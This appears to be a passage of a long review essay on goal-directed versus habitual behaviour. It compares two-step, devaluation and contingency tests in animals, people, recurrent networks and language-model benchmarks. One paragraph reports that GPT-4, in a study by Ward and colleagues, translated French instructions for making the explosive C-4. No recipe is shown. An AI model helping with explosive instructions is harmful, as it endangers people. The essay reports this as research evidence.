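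In a 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the brain. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and that activity in this network then carries out a second, faster learning process.

### Adding episodic memory

When its activity is reset, a network of this kind loses what it learned during the episode. In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) added a memory that saves the network's internal state with a cue from the environment. When a similar cue appears later, the memory returns the saved state, and a learned gate controls how much of it enters the network's current activity.

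They tested this network on a two-step task in which the better state had a 10 per cent chance of changing on every trial. In the second half of each 100-trial block, a cue could remind the agent of a particular earlier trial. If the agent reached the same second-stage state as on that trial, it always got the same reward as before. An agent using the memory in a model-free way would repeat the old action if it had led to reward. An agent using it in a model-based way would choose the action most likely to lead back to the old state if that state had been rewarded, even if it had first reached that state through a rare transition.

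Ritter and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of strategies to the network's choices. On cued trials, the network used its episodic memory in a model-based way and learned from the latest trial in both model-based and model-free ways. An earlier study had found the same combination in people. Episodic memory also helped the network earn more reward than a network without it.

### How an agent can pass without planning

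Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an agent can produce the model-based pattern without predicting where its actions lead. They used a simpler task with common transitions on 80 per cent of trials and one option in each second-stage state. One state rewarded the agent on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

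In this task, even the simple model-free learner had a positive interaction score, although its updates ignored transitions, because its preferences before a trial are related to what happens on that trial. When the learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the correct one, which commonly leads to the better state. A correct choice produces a rewarded rare transition on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of trials, while an incorrect choice does so on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent. Rewarded rare transitions therefore tend to follow choices that the learner only weakly preferred, and it is less likely to repeat these even after a reward.

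Akam and colleagues corrected this by adding the tendency to repeat correct choices as a predictor in the regression. The false interaction disappeared for the model-free learner, while the planner kept about two-thirds of its interaction. When the reward probabilities drifted instead of swapping, the predictor also had to include the size of the difference between them. The false interaction was very small in the original task, so it casts little doubt on the early human results.

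The correction does not help with agents that represent the situation differently from the experimenter. One such agent treats the last trial's state and reward as a cue. It learns by trial and error to choose A after a reward in the pink state or no reward in the blue state, and to choose B after a reward in the blue state or no reward in the pink state. These four rules are a fixed habit, but they make the agent switch to B after a rewarded rare transition from A to blue, just as a planner would.

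A more capable version of this agent infers a hidden state: which second-stage state is currently more likely to give a reward. In Wang and colleagues' task, an agent that begins an episode with even odds and receives a reward in the blue state should assign a 90 per cent probability to blue being the better state. If it then visits pink and gets nothing, that probability should rise to almost 99 per cent. The agent then needs only a rule to choose B when blue is better and A when pink is better. This rule works because B usually leads to blue, but the agent doesn't have to represent that fact or use it to predict anything.

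Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Akam and colleagues, and suspect that their network works this way. Their result therefore shows that model-free training can produce flexible learning in a network's activity, but it is weak evidence that the network plans. The same doubt applies to Ritter and colleagues' network, because if each action's usual destination never changes, a recalled reward in the blue state can serve as a cue to choose B.

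Mice may use a similar strategy. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), researchers activated or inhibited dopamine neurons when mice learned the outcome of a two-step trial. Neither intervention affected the next choice, although control tests confirmed that both worked. A reward in one second-stage state also reduced the dopamine response when the mouse reached the other state on the next trial. This suggests that the mice inferred which state was currently better, because a mouse that treated the two states as separate would have no reason to lower its estimate of one after a reward in the other.

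### Proposed fixes

Analysing outcomes from more than one trial back can identify the agent that uses the last outcome as a cue, because earlier outcomes don't affect its choices. The influence of past outcomes fades gradually for both a planner and the agent that infers a hidden state, so Akam and colleagues recommend fitting models of both to the choices and comparing how well they fit. This identified the right agent in their simulations, which had ten sessions of 10,000 trials per agent. They caution that it will be harder with real participants, who complete fewer trials and may mix strategies.

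They also suggest limiting training, since an agent needs long experience to discover the link between recent rewards and the best action. People usually do only about 200 trials, after the experimenter has explained the transitions. Limiting training is much less practical for a network that learns the task through reinforcement over many episodes.

Another option is to make planning more worthwhile, but this can backfire. In the original task, Akam and colleagues' planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and their simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, so planning brought no benefit. In their simplified task, the planner won on 64.9 per cent and the learner on 59.4 per cent. However, the simplified task's stronger contrast between good and bad states also makes the hidden-state rule easier to learn, and an agent using that rule earned about as much as the planner.

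Kool and colleagues increased the benefit of planning in another way. Each trial of their task begins with one of two pairs of options. Both pairs lead to the same two second-stage states, and each option always leads to the same one. A planner can apply what it learns with one pair to the other, whereas a model-free learner must learn about each pair separately. Payoffs drift randomly, so participants can't learn to expect regular swaps. The median w was 0.48 in this task and 0.27 in the original. People with a higher w earned more in the new task (correlation 0.55) but not significantly more in the original one (0.10). People seem to plan more when planning earns them more, although Kool and colleagues note that other features of the new task might have caused the increase.

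A more direct fix is to change where the first-stage actions lead. If A sometimes leads mostly to pink and sometimes mostly to blue, the agent can no longer choose correctly just by knowing which state is rewarded. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used such reversals in an animal version of the task for this reason. The agent in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) also faced reversals, signaled by a cue.

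A recurrent network would have to encounter reversals during training. If the transitions had always been fixed, even a planner might have stored them in its weights and be unable to revise them during the test. After training with reversals, a network could still use a shortcut by learning the right action for each of the four combinations of which state is rewarded and where A usually leads. Akam and colleagues point out that this shortcut is harder to learn, because neither fact alone determines the action. As with goal inputs, combinations that never occurred in training would make a stronger test.

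Wang and colleagues expect more explicit planning to emerge from more varied tasks. They cite work by Roman Ilin and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks on random mazes. The networks approximated dynamic programming, a standard method of calculating values from a model. A short list of situations and responses is not enough to solve mazes that are all different.

Akam and colleagues also suggest examining neural activity, which is easier in an artificial network because researchers can record and alter every unit. Before a planner acts, its activity should represent the state it expects to reach, and altering that representation should change its choice. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) used meta-learning to train a recurrent network to select its own computations. In simple choice tasks, the network approximated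 the algorithms and representations of optimal symbolic models. This suggests that a network's activity can support a form of deliberation, but choosing in this way does not require predicting a sequence of future states.

### Two-step scores and devaluation in people

If the two-step task and the devaluation test measure the same ability, people who score as model-based on the two-step task should stop working for a devalued outcome in the devaluation test. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) compared the two in 13 men. In the devaluation test, participants chose between pictures that had led to chocolate milk, tomato juice or a neutral drink. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they were full and chose again without receiving the chocolate milk or tomato juice.

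Men who shifted their choices more after devaluation also had higher interaction scores on the two-step task (rank correlation 0.71). The correlation between this shift and w was 0.50. Both correlations were significant in one-tailed tests, but their true size is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) reports larger experiments that combined the two tests. In the first, 90 people played two interleaved two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. Each choice cost one cent, so the sensible response was to stop playing for those coins. Participants saw no outcomes during the test, as in an extinction test with rats.

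People with stronger model-based learning were more likely to stop responding for a devalued outcome. In the regression on stay probabilities, the interaction between reward and transition, which measures model-based learning, was 0.08 for a person of average sensitivity to devaluation. It rose by 0.10 for each standard deviation of extra sensitivity (p = 0.003), so it was more than twice as large in people one standard deviation above average and close to zero in people one standard deviation below.

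Participants could have passed this test without using anything they had learned about the options, because the colour of the screen's border showed which coin was available. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people and a single game, in which one second-stage state paid gold and the other silver. They devalued the coin that had recently been easier to win, so participants had to use what they had learned about where each first-stage option led. The result was stronger. The interaction averaged 0.24 and rose by 0.15 for each standard deviation of sensitivity to devaluation (p < 0.001).

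Participants' understanding of the instructions did not explain the relationship in either experiment. Nor did the number of worthless coins they collected when the coins were freely available, which measured how well the devaluation had worked.

The strength of model-free learning did not predict persistence in Friedel and colleagues' experiment or in either of Gillan and colleagues' experiments. If cached values drive habits, we might expect people with stronger model-free learning to persist more. Gillan and colleagues suggest that habits may be a default that planning overrides, or that model-free learning may have little to do with habit formation. The second possibility fits the accounts of habit based on repetition or action chunks.

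These results support using the two-step task to measure goal-directed control in people who have had brief training and know how the transitions work. They give much weaker support for doing so in a network trained extensively on fixed transitions. Such a network might rely on the rule "when blue has been giving coins, choose B". If it is then told that blue's coins are worthless, it may keep choosing B, because the rule depends on where coins have appeared and not on what they are worth.

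## Two-step and revaluation tasks given to language models

Like Wang and colleagues' recurrent network, a language model can learn from rewards with its weights frozen. The experimenter writes out what has happened so far, and the model reads the whole record before each choice.

### The two-step task as a story

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the two-step task into a story about a space traveller looking for treasure. Each day, the traveller takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y but sometimes lands on the other planet. The traveller then trades with one of two local aliens for treasure or junk. The probabilities work as in the original task.

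*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reuses the story and includes the full prompt. The prompt explains the aim, then lists the previous days, one per line, with the ship, planet, alien and result. It ends with the question of which ship to take, followed by the first word of the answer, "Planet", so the model's next token (a word or part of a word) should be X or Y. A program then decides where the ship lands, adds this to the text and adds a question about the aliens in the same format. Both studies set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero, so repeated runs differed mainly in where the ships landed and what the aliens gave.

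The text version of the two-step task is easier than the human one in at least one respect, because a language model has the whole history of trials in its context. People have to remember it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret AI performance, cites evidence that they plan less in this task when their working memory is overloaded.

The story also reveals the task's structure, because each ship is named after its usual destination. Suppose the model takes the ship to Y but lands on X by chance. If it returns to planets where it found treasure and avoids those where it found junk, it will choose the ship to X after treasure and the ship to Y after junk, as a planner would. It can do this by matching planet names, without learning how often ships go astray. Akam and colleagues' agents used a similar shortcut, but they had to learn which action went with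 which state.

### GPT-3 and CogBench

Binz and Schulz tested the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) in 200 runs of 20 days. GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice of ship after a rare landing that brought treasure (t = −6.16, p < 0.001) and more likely to repeat it after one that brought junk (t = 2.33, p = 0.01). A planner would show both effects, so they concluded that the model relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

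The effects were fairly small. The two tests together cover all 3,800 days that were followed by another day, so they appear to compare rare with common landings, first among rewarded days and then among unrewarded days. If so, the test statistics imply differences of at most about 15 percentage points after treasure and 6 after junk. The tests also treat days as independent, although days in the same run share a history, so the result for junk is less secure than its p-value suggests.

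Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that GPT-3 reasoned from a model of the task. Binz and Schulz told it either that substance A produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which produces C. Adding B by hand should affect C only in the second case, but GPT-3 made the same predictions in both cases.

Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the two-step task to 35 models, with 100 runs of 20 days as the default. They measured "model-basedness" by the interaction between reward and transition in a regression on stay probabilities, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1. Proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Larger models were more model-based (regression coefficient 0.48, p < 0.001), while the amount of training data and the inclusion of code had no clear effect.

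Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that model-basedness emerges in high-performing models, but they also note that planning earns no more treasure than model-free learning in this task. A third factor, such as how well a model follows the story, might therefore explain why model-basedness and performance rise together.

In five models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised model-basedness by about 65 per cent on average, and asking the model to state the relevant principles before reasoning raised it by about 119 per cent. The weights were the same each time, so a model-basedness score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

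### Reward and transition revaluation in CogEval

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, adapted the six-state test that Momennejad and others had given to people in 2017. In their simplest story, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50. The model has to pick the room that will earn the most, which is room 2. The story then continues in one of two ways:

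- In reward revaluation, the model finds itself in room 3, goes on to room 5 and finds $100 there. Room 6 still contains $50.
- In transition revaluation, room 3 suddenly leads to room 6, and room 4 leads to room 5.

After either change, the right answer is room 1. The researchers used six layouts, ranging from simple lines and trees to dense clusters, and set the stories in terms of rooms, social ties or objects. For each prompt, they collected 30 responses at each of three temperatures from the OpenAI models, and one from the others. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

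| Model | Best path before any change | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| davinci-003 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Claude-1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-20B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Cohere | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Bard | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

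(CogEval puts Claude-1 at 52 billion parameters and CogBench puts it at 100 billion, so the model sizes behind CogBench's regression are partly guesswork.)

The results after a change are hard to interpret, mainly because none of these models reliably found the best path in the original environment, and guessing between two rooms would score 0.5. In a LoCA experiment, such a result would be inconclusive. Wrong answers after a change therefore can't show that a model was stuck on its old choice.

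The scores are also not clear evidence of a successor representation, which should do better after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation. Six of the nine models showed this pattern, but the differences were small compared with the variation between tasks, and the other three models showed the reverse. A separate condition, in which a change in reward called for a new policy, was much harder. Claude-1 scored highest, at 0.28, and GPT-4 scored 0.21.

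In densely connected layouts, the models typically erred by using connections that did not exist, taking needlessly long routes, or going round in loops. More than 20 per cent of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented connection. At temperature 0, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. Yet the models could list the individual connections well when asked.

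Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no ready-made ability to plan. They suggested that the models did better on simple layouts because the prompt spelled out every route, so a model had to correct only one step after a change. The models did worse on a tree with 7 places than on parallel lines with 12, which supports this explanation.

Instructions to reason helped inconsistently. They raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00 when a new door created a shortcut, but left it at about 0.5 when the shortcut was a portal.

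CogEval also lacks the training phase of a devaluation experiment. The model reads about each path once, so it has no practised action that could have become a habit. A wrong answer therefore cannot be evidence of habit, even if the model solved the original problem. A correct answer does show that the model can work out the consequences of a described change.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of CogEval's two revaluation conditions with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model would probably handle the six-room story easily, because it could write out both paths and compare them.

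*NeuReasoner* (2026), one of two newer benchmarks that include the two-step task, applies CogBench to Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which can either answer directly or reason first. The comparison is useful because both modes use the same weights. However, the benchmark runs the two-step task only once, for about 25 trials. Such a run would contain seven or eight rare transitions, perhaps four of them rewarded, which is too few to measure how a reward after a rare transition affects the next choice.

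The two-step task in *S1CogBench* (2026) varies both the transitions and the value of the outcomes. This design is better suited to the question because changing the transitions makes shortcuts harder, and changing the outcome values is close to devaluation.

Maze tests suggest that a language model might fail a revaluation test in one format and pass the same test in another. In *SpatialBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning step by step, solved 86 per cent of small mazes when the prompt described them as a series of tokens, but 34 per cent when the prompt showed them as a visual grid. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without step-by-step reasoning and solved 78 per cent with it.

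### Models trained to imitate people

Some recent work on language models and the two-step task measures how well a model predicts people's choices. Centaur was built for this purpose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes it as a specialized model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, unlike general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, using Psych-101, a collection of human choices from many experiments. It scores each model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's choice. On three sets of two-step data, the scores were around 0.5, or a typical probability of about 61 per cent. Guessing at random between two options would score 0.69.

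A good score of this kind shows that a model can predict how people behave, whether or not it would behave that way itself. If a person keeps choosing a devalued outcome out of habit, an accurate model has to predict that the person will persist. The model might make that prediction through planning, habit or some other process, and we can't tell which from the prediction.

The same applies to studies of the imitator's internal activity. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used internal features of language models that simulated human choices to refine standard theories of human decision-making. The refined theories fitted new human data better, which is evidence about people but provides little evidence about how a language model controls its own choices.

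*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* instead assesses Centaur by the parts an agent would need for the two-step task. It lists gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate actions using the transitions, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome. The second requirement seems too strong, since Akam and colleagues built agents that did well without predicting where their actions led.

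An experimenter should state whether the model is choosing for itself or predicting what a person would choose. *S1CogBench* makes this distinction in three other tasks by running each one both ways. GPT-3 and the models in CogBench and CogEval had to choose for themselves, but because they had learned from text written by people, some of their choices may still reflect how a person in the story would act.

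### Temporal-difference signals in Llama 3 70B

A model's choices are often consistent with several mechanisms, so researchers have begun to look for the mechanism inside the model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3 70B for the prediction errors that an agent uses to learn cached values.

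In a simplified two-step task where each action had a fixed result, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again to get a reward. It completed 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first 7 episodes of each run. Llama often learned the best policy, while a version with 8 billion parameters performed at about chance.

The researchers then fitted three models to Llama's choices, with lower scores indicating a better fit. A temporal-difference learner scored 2,729, a version that used only immediate reward scored 2,864, and a model that repeated past actions scored 5,745, which was worse than guessing. None of the three was a planner, and when actions have fixed results, a planner and a temporal-difference learner converge on the same actions. The temporal-difference learner's good fit therefore does not show that Llama lacked a model of the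 task.

Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activity to look for the prediction error. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the fitted learner's prediction errors was in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, and its activity correlated with them at 0.58. Its activity rose sharply when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state.

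A search through so many features is likely to find some correlation, so the interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers set the prediction-error feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like those of a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. Setting the prediction-error feature to a large negative value also made later layers track values and prediction errors less closely.

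Llama therefore seems to compute and use something like a prediction error, although it was trained only to predict text. Its choices are not necessarily habitual, because a prediction error can also train a successor representation.

Another of their experiments suggests that this may happen in Llama. The researchers showed Llama 401 steps of a random walk through three clusters of five places, with no rewards. Llama's features matched a successor representation better than a table of single-step transitions (maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). Switching off the feature that best matched the prediction error lowered Llama's accuracy in predicting the next place from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The original accuracy was close to the best possible, because each place had about four neighbours and the walk chose among them at random. The researchers did not give Llama a transition revaluation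 test, which a pure successor representation should fail.

Similar signals appeared when Llama predicted the moves of another agent, a temporal-difference learner in a 5 by 5 grid. Some of Llama's features closely tracked the learner's prediction errors, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions significantly worse. A value signal inside a language model may therefore represent the values of an agent the model is predicting, so a researcher who finds one still has to show that it affects the model's own choices.

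### Maps made of separate links

A planner stores single steps and combines them when it makes a choice. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether 11 open-weight language models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, store relationships in this way. In each prompt, they stated two relationships, such as "Alice's daughter is Beth" and "Beth's daughter is Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

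A model could store the two links separately and join them when it gets the question, or it could work out Carol's place in the whole family as it reads, so that its representation of Carol already includes her relationship to Alice. This resembles the difference between a planner and an agent that uses a successor representation.

Qin and colleagues tested how a model represents family relationships by recording its activity as it read two prompts. In both, Carol was Beth's daughter. In the first, Beth was Alice's daughter, so Carol was Alice's granddaughter. In the second, Beth was Alice's mother, so Carol was Alice's sister. They then copied the activity for the relationship between Beth and Carol, up to and including Carol's name, from the second prompt into the first. The model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister if that activity encoded her place in the whole family, but still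 as Alice's granddaughter if it encoded only her link to Beth.

The models mostly answered as if Carol were still the granddaughter, and this pattern held across models and types of relationship. But some answers shifted towards the other prompt, mainly in family trees. The models therefore seem to rely mainly on separate links but sometimes use relationships they have combined in advance.

This appears to conflict with the successor-like features in Llama, but the tasks were very different. Llama was given hundreds of steps of a random walk, whereas Qin and colleagues' models were given two sentences. A model might store a few stated facts as separate links and summarize long experience in another form. If so, a revaluation test that describes the environment in a few sentences could give a different result from one where the model learns it through many trials.

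Keeping links separate should make transition revaluation easier, because a model can replace one without changing the others. However, Qin and colleagues asked only about relationships and offered no rewards or choices between actions. Joining two links is also much easier than finding a route through CogEval's dense clusters, where models failed even though they could list the connections.

In a final experiment, the researchers gave a model a false memory by changing a small part of what it had stored about Alice. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now named someone else as Beth's mother. A model can therefore answer a question correctly and get its reverse wrong. To check that a model has registered a changed transition, an experimenter should ask where the action now leads, since a planner would need the answer in that direction.

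### What internal evidence adds to choices

Internal evidence can help explain why a model fails. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent whose behaviour is directed at a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the ability to reach it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, simple programs used to look for goal-relevant information in a model's internal activity before and after it reasons.

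In a revaluation test, a probe could show which reward the model represents when it chooses. Like DreamerV3's predicted rewards, this would help distinguish a model that failed to represent the new reward from one that represented it but failed to use it. Because a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, the researcher would then have to change the representation and see whether the choice changes too.

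Such an intervention could also distinguish planning from the shortcut in the spaceship story. If the model only matches planet names, changing its internal representation of where a ship usually lands should have little effect on its choices. Demircan and colleagues altered a learning signal, and Qin and colleagues altered stored relationships, but neither group changed a model's stored link between an action and its outcome to see whether the model would still choose the action.

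## Breaking the link between an action and its result

A contingency test changes how much difference an action makes to an outcome. Psychologists measure that difference by subtracting one probability from another:

contingency = probability of the outcome with the action − probability of the outcome without it

Suppose a session has 100 short intervals, and a rat presses a lever in 60 of them. In training, an interval with a press has a 0.5 chance of ending in a pellet, and an interval without a press has no chance. The contingency is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the rat earns about 30 pellets. The experimenter then starts delivering a pellet in half of the intervals without a press, so the contingency falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The rat now gets about 50 pellets. Food still follows half of its presses, but the rat would get about 50 pellets even if it never pressed.

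### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Free outcomes are one of several ways to break or reverse the link. The table compares four, each starting from the training described above. The last column applies them to a software agent that has learned to restart a server whenever an error appears.

| Change | Chance of a pellet with a press | Chance without a press | Contingency | Version for the software agent |
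|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A restart clears the error half the time, and nothing else does |
| Free outcomes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | The error clears half the time, with or without a restart |
| Omission | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | An automatic repair clears the error half the time, but a restart cancels it |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing clears the error |
| Lost effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | The restart command does nothing, but the error sometimes clears by itself |

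Three of these changes bring the contingency to 0, but the agent experiences them differently. In extinction, the outcome disappears, so an agent may stop acting simply because there is nothing left to gain. When an action loses its effect, the outcome still comes from another source, but it follows the action less often than before. If the pellets kept coming at the old rate of 0.5, a rat could not tell a disconnected lever from free outcomes. With free outcomes, the outcome follows the action as often as before, so a decline in the action is better evidence that the agent compares acting with not acting.

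### Experiments with animals

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, set the chance of water separately for each second with a press and each second without one. All 57 rats learned to press under a high positive contingency. He then moved them to a lower, zero or negative one, and pressing declined in each case. Under the zero contingency, a press was as likely to bring water as it had been in training, so extinction can't explain the decline.

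Animals can behave very differently under two kinds of zero contingency, one where food still comes and one where it stops. In Epstein and Skinner (1980), *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, hungry pigeons pecked rapidly at a moving dot that came before food. Pecking fell almost to zero when the food no longer had any relation to the dot, then returned to nearly 200 pecks a minute when the food stopped altogether. The experiment broke the link between a signal and food rather than between an action and food, but the result is a reason not to use extinction as a substitute for free outcomes.

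A free-outcome test can also miss knowledge that the animal has. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016) trained rats to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate ones. In each second, the first press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing that lever's pellet. The experimenters then began delivering one kind of pellet with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. Pressing its lever no longer made that pellet more likely, while the other pellet still came only from pressing its lever.

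The researchers tested the rats' choice in extinction because free food can itself prompt an animal to act, which can hide what it has learned. Rats that had never received cocaine showed no significant preference between the levers, even after ten days of free pellets. Habit is a poor explanation for this, because the same rats had passed a devaluation test. They pressed less for whichever pellet they had just eaten their fill of, so they knew which lever gave which pellet. Halbout and colleagues suggest that the rats were slow to learn about the free pellets because the two kinds of pellet were so similar.

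The classic example of omission involves pigeons. If a key lights up shortly before grain arrives, pigeons start pecking it, and they continue even if each peck cancels the grain. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave each bird trials with a red key, where pecking cancelled the grain, and trials with a white key, where pecking had no effect. They matched how often grain came on the two kinds of trial. The birds were sensitive to the penalty on the red key, although it didn't stop them pecking.

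These pigeons were therefore at least somewhat sensitive to the effect of pecking. They probably kept pecking because pigeons tend to peck at signals of food. Whenever a bird doesn't peck, grain follows the light, which strengthens the light as a signal and leads the bird to peck again. Pecking can therefore persist under omission without the kind of habit that devaluation tests look for.

Lever pressing usually gives way more easily. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The experimenters then delivered the stimulation every 10 seconds to a mouse that left the lever alone, and each press delayed it by 15 seconds. All the mice cut down their pressing within three sessions. (In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, briefly trained mice also cut down under a similar schedule,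 but mice with much longer training did not.)

There seems to be no published omission test of a language-model agent. One could adapt the mouse experiment by using a help desk that answers every request in the order it arrives, but moves a request to the back of the queue whenever the agent asks about it. An agent that keeps asking would wait longer than one that does nothing.

### Intention as a guaranteed-outcome test

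In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) arrived at almost the same test from philosophy while seeking a definition of intention that an observer could apply to an AI system. In their example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. In general, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action at least as good as the one it chose.

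For a policy and an alternative to it, the condition is:

expected utility of the policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the policy would have produced it

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat and the effort of pressing a lever subtracts 0.1. If pressing gives a 0.5 chance of a pellet, pressing is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0. If the rat is then guaranteed the same pellets whether or not it presses, waiting is worth 0.5, which is more than pressing, so the rat pressed in order to get pellets. Pressing also makes the lever click, but guaranteeing the click would leave waiting at 0, still less than pressing, so the click is only a side effect.

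A free-outcome experiment makes nearly the same change, but it matches the overall probability of the outcome, whereas Ward and colleagues' guarantee provides it on exactly the occasions when the action would have produced it. The definition also parallels the belief and desire criteria for goal-directed action, because an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility.

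An action may have several purposes. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. She might stop only if she could have all three without giving. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative good enough. If an experimenter guarantees just one outcome and the behaviour doesn't change, this doesn't show that the action is a habit, because the agent may have another purpose.

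Intermediate steps count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire beans if it would skip that step when the beans were already there.

An observer usually can't see an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy after any change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. Halbout and colleagues' rats did not meet this standard, because they failed to adjust to free pellets even though they were clearly working for particular foods.

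Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of the test on GPT-4. When they told the model to get the user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained the word, but continued when the message mentioned an apple instead. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

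The extra sentence also named the explosive, which is a more plausible explanation for the refusal. Naming it may have changed what the model took the text to be about or given more weight to avoiding harm. A control message could name C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model refused that too, the guarantee would not be the cause. These were single demonstrations, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

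### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the closest thing to a free-outcome test of a language-model agent. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through a small grid towards a goal square. It received the whole grid as text, and the prompt explained the symbols for a key and a door. The agent picked up the key automatically when it entered the key's square. Without the key, the door acted as a wall.

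In 100 runs, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key and reached the goal every time. In another 100 runs, the researchers removed the door but left the key. Reaching the goal no longer depended on collecting the key, so the contingency between the two fell from 1 to 0. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of these runs.

The fall from 100 to 17 per cent is strong evidence that the model mostly collected the key because of the door. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, getting through the door was the purpose of collecting it. The remaining 17 per cent looks more like persistence, though in some of those runs the key may have happened to lie on a short route to the goal.

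The model's mistakes are better evidence that the key attracted it. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route to the goal, 75 per cent went towards the key, compared with about half expected from random moves. But about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, so the useless key did little to harm its performance.

In a second experiment, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. Each grid had a control with the same layout but no key.

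| Measure | With the key | Matched control without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that collected the key | 67.3% | – |

If the model had ignored the key and had no other reason to prefer either path, it would have collected the key about half the time. The researchers conclude that the key drew the model to its path and lowered its success. The evidence that it lowered success is weaker, because the difference is about four runs in a hundred. Comparing the 67.3 per cent with how often the model took the same path in the control grid could confirm that the key drew it there.

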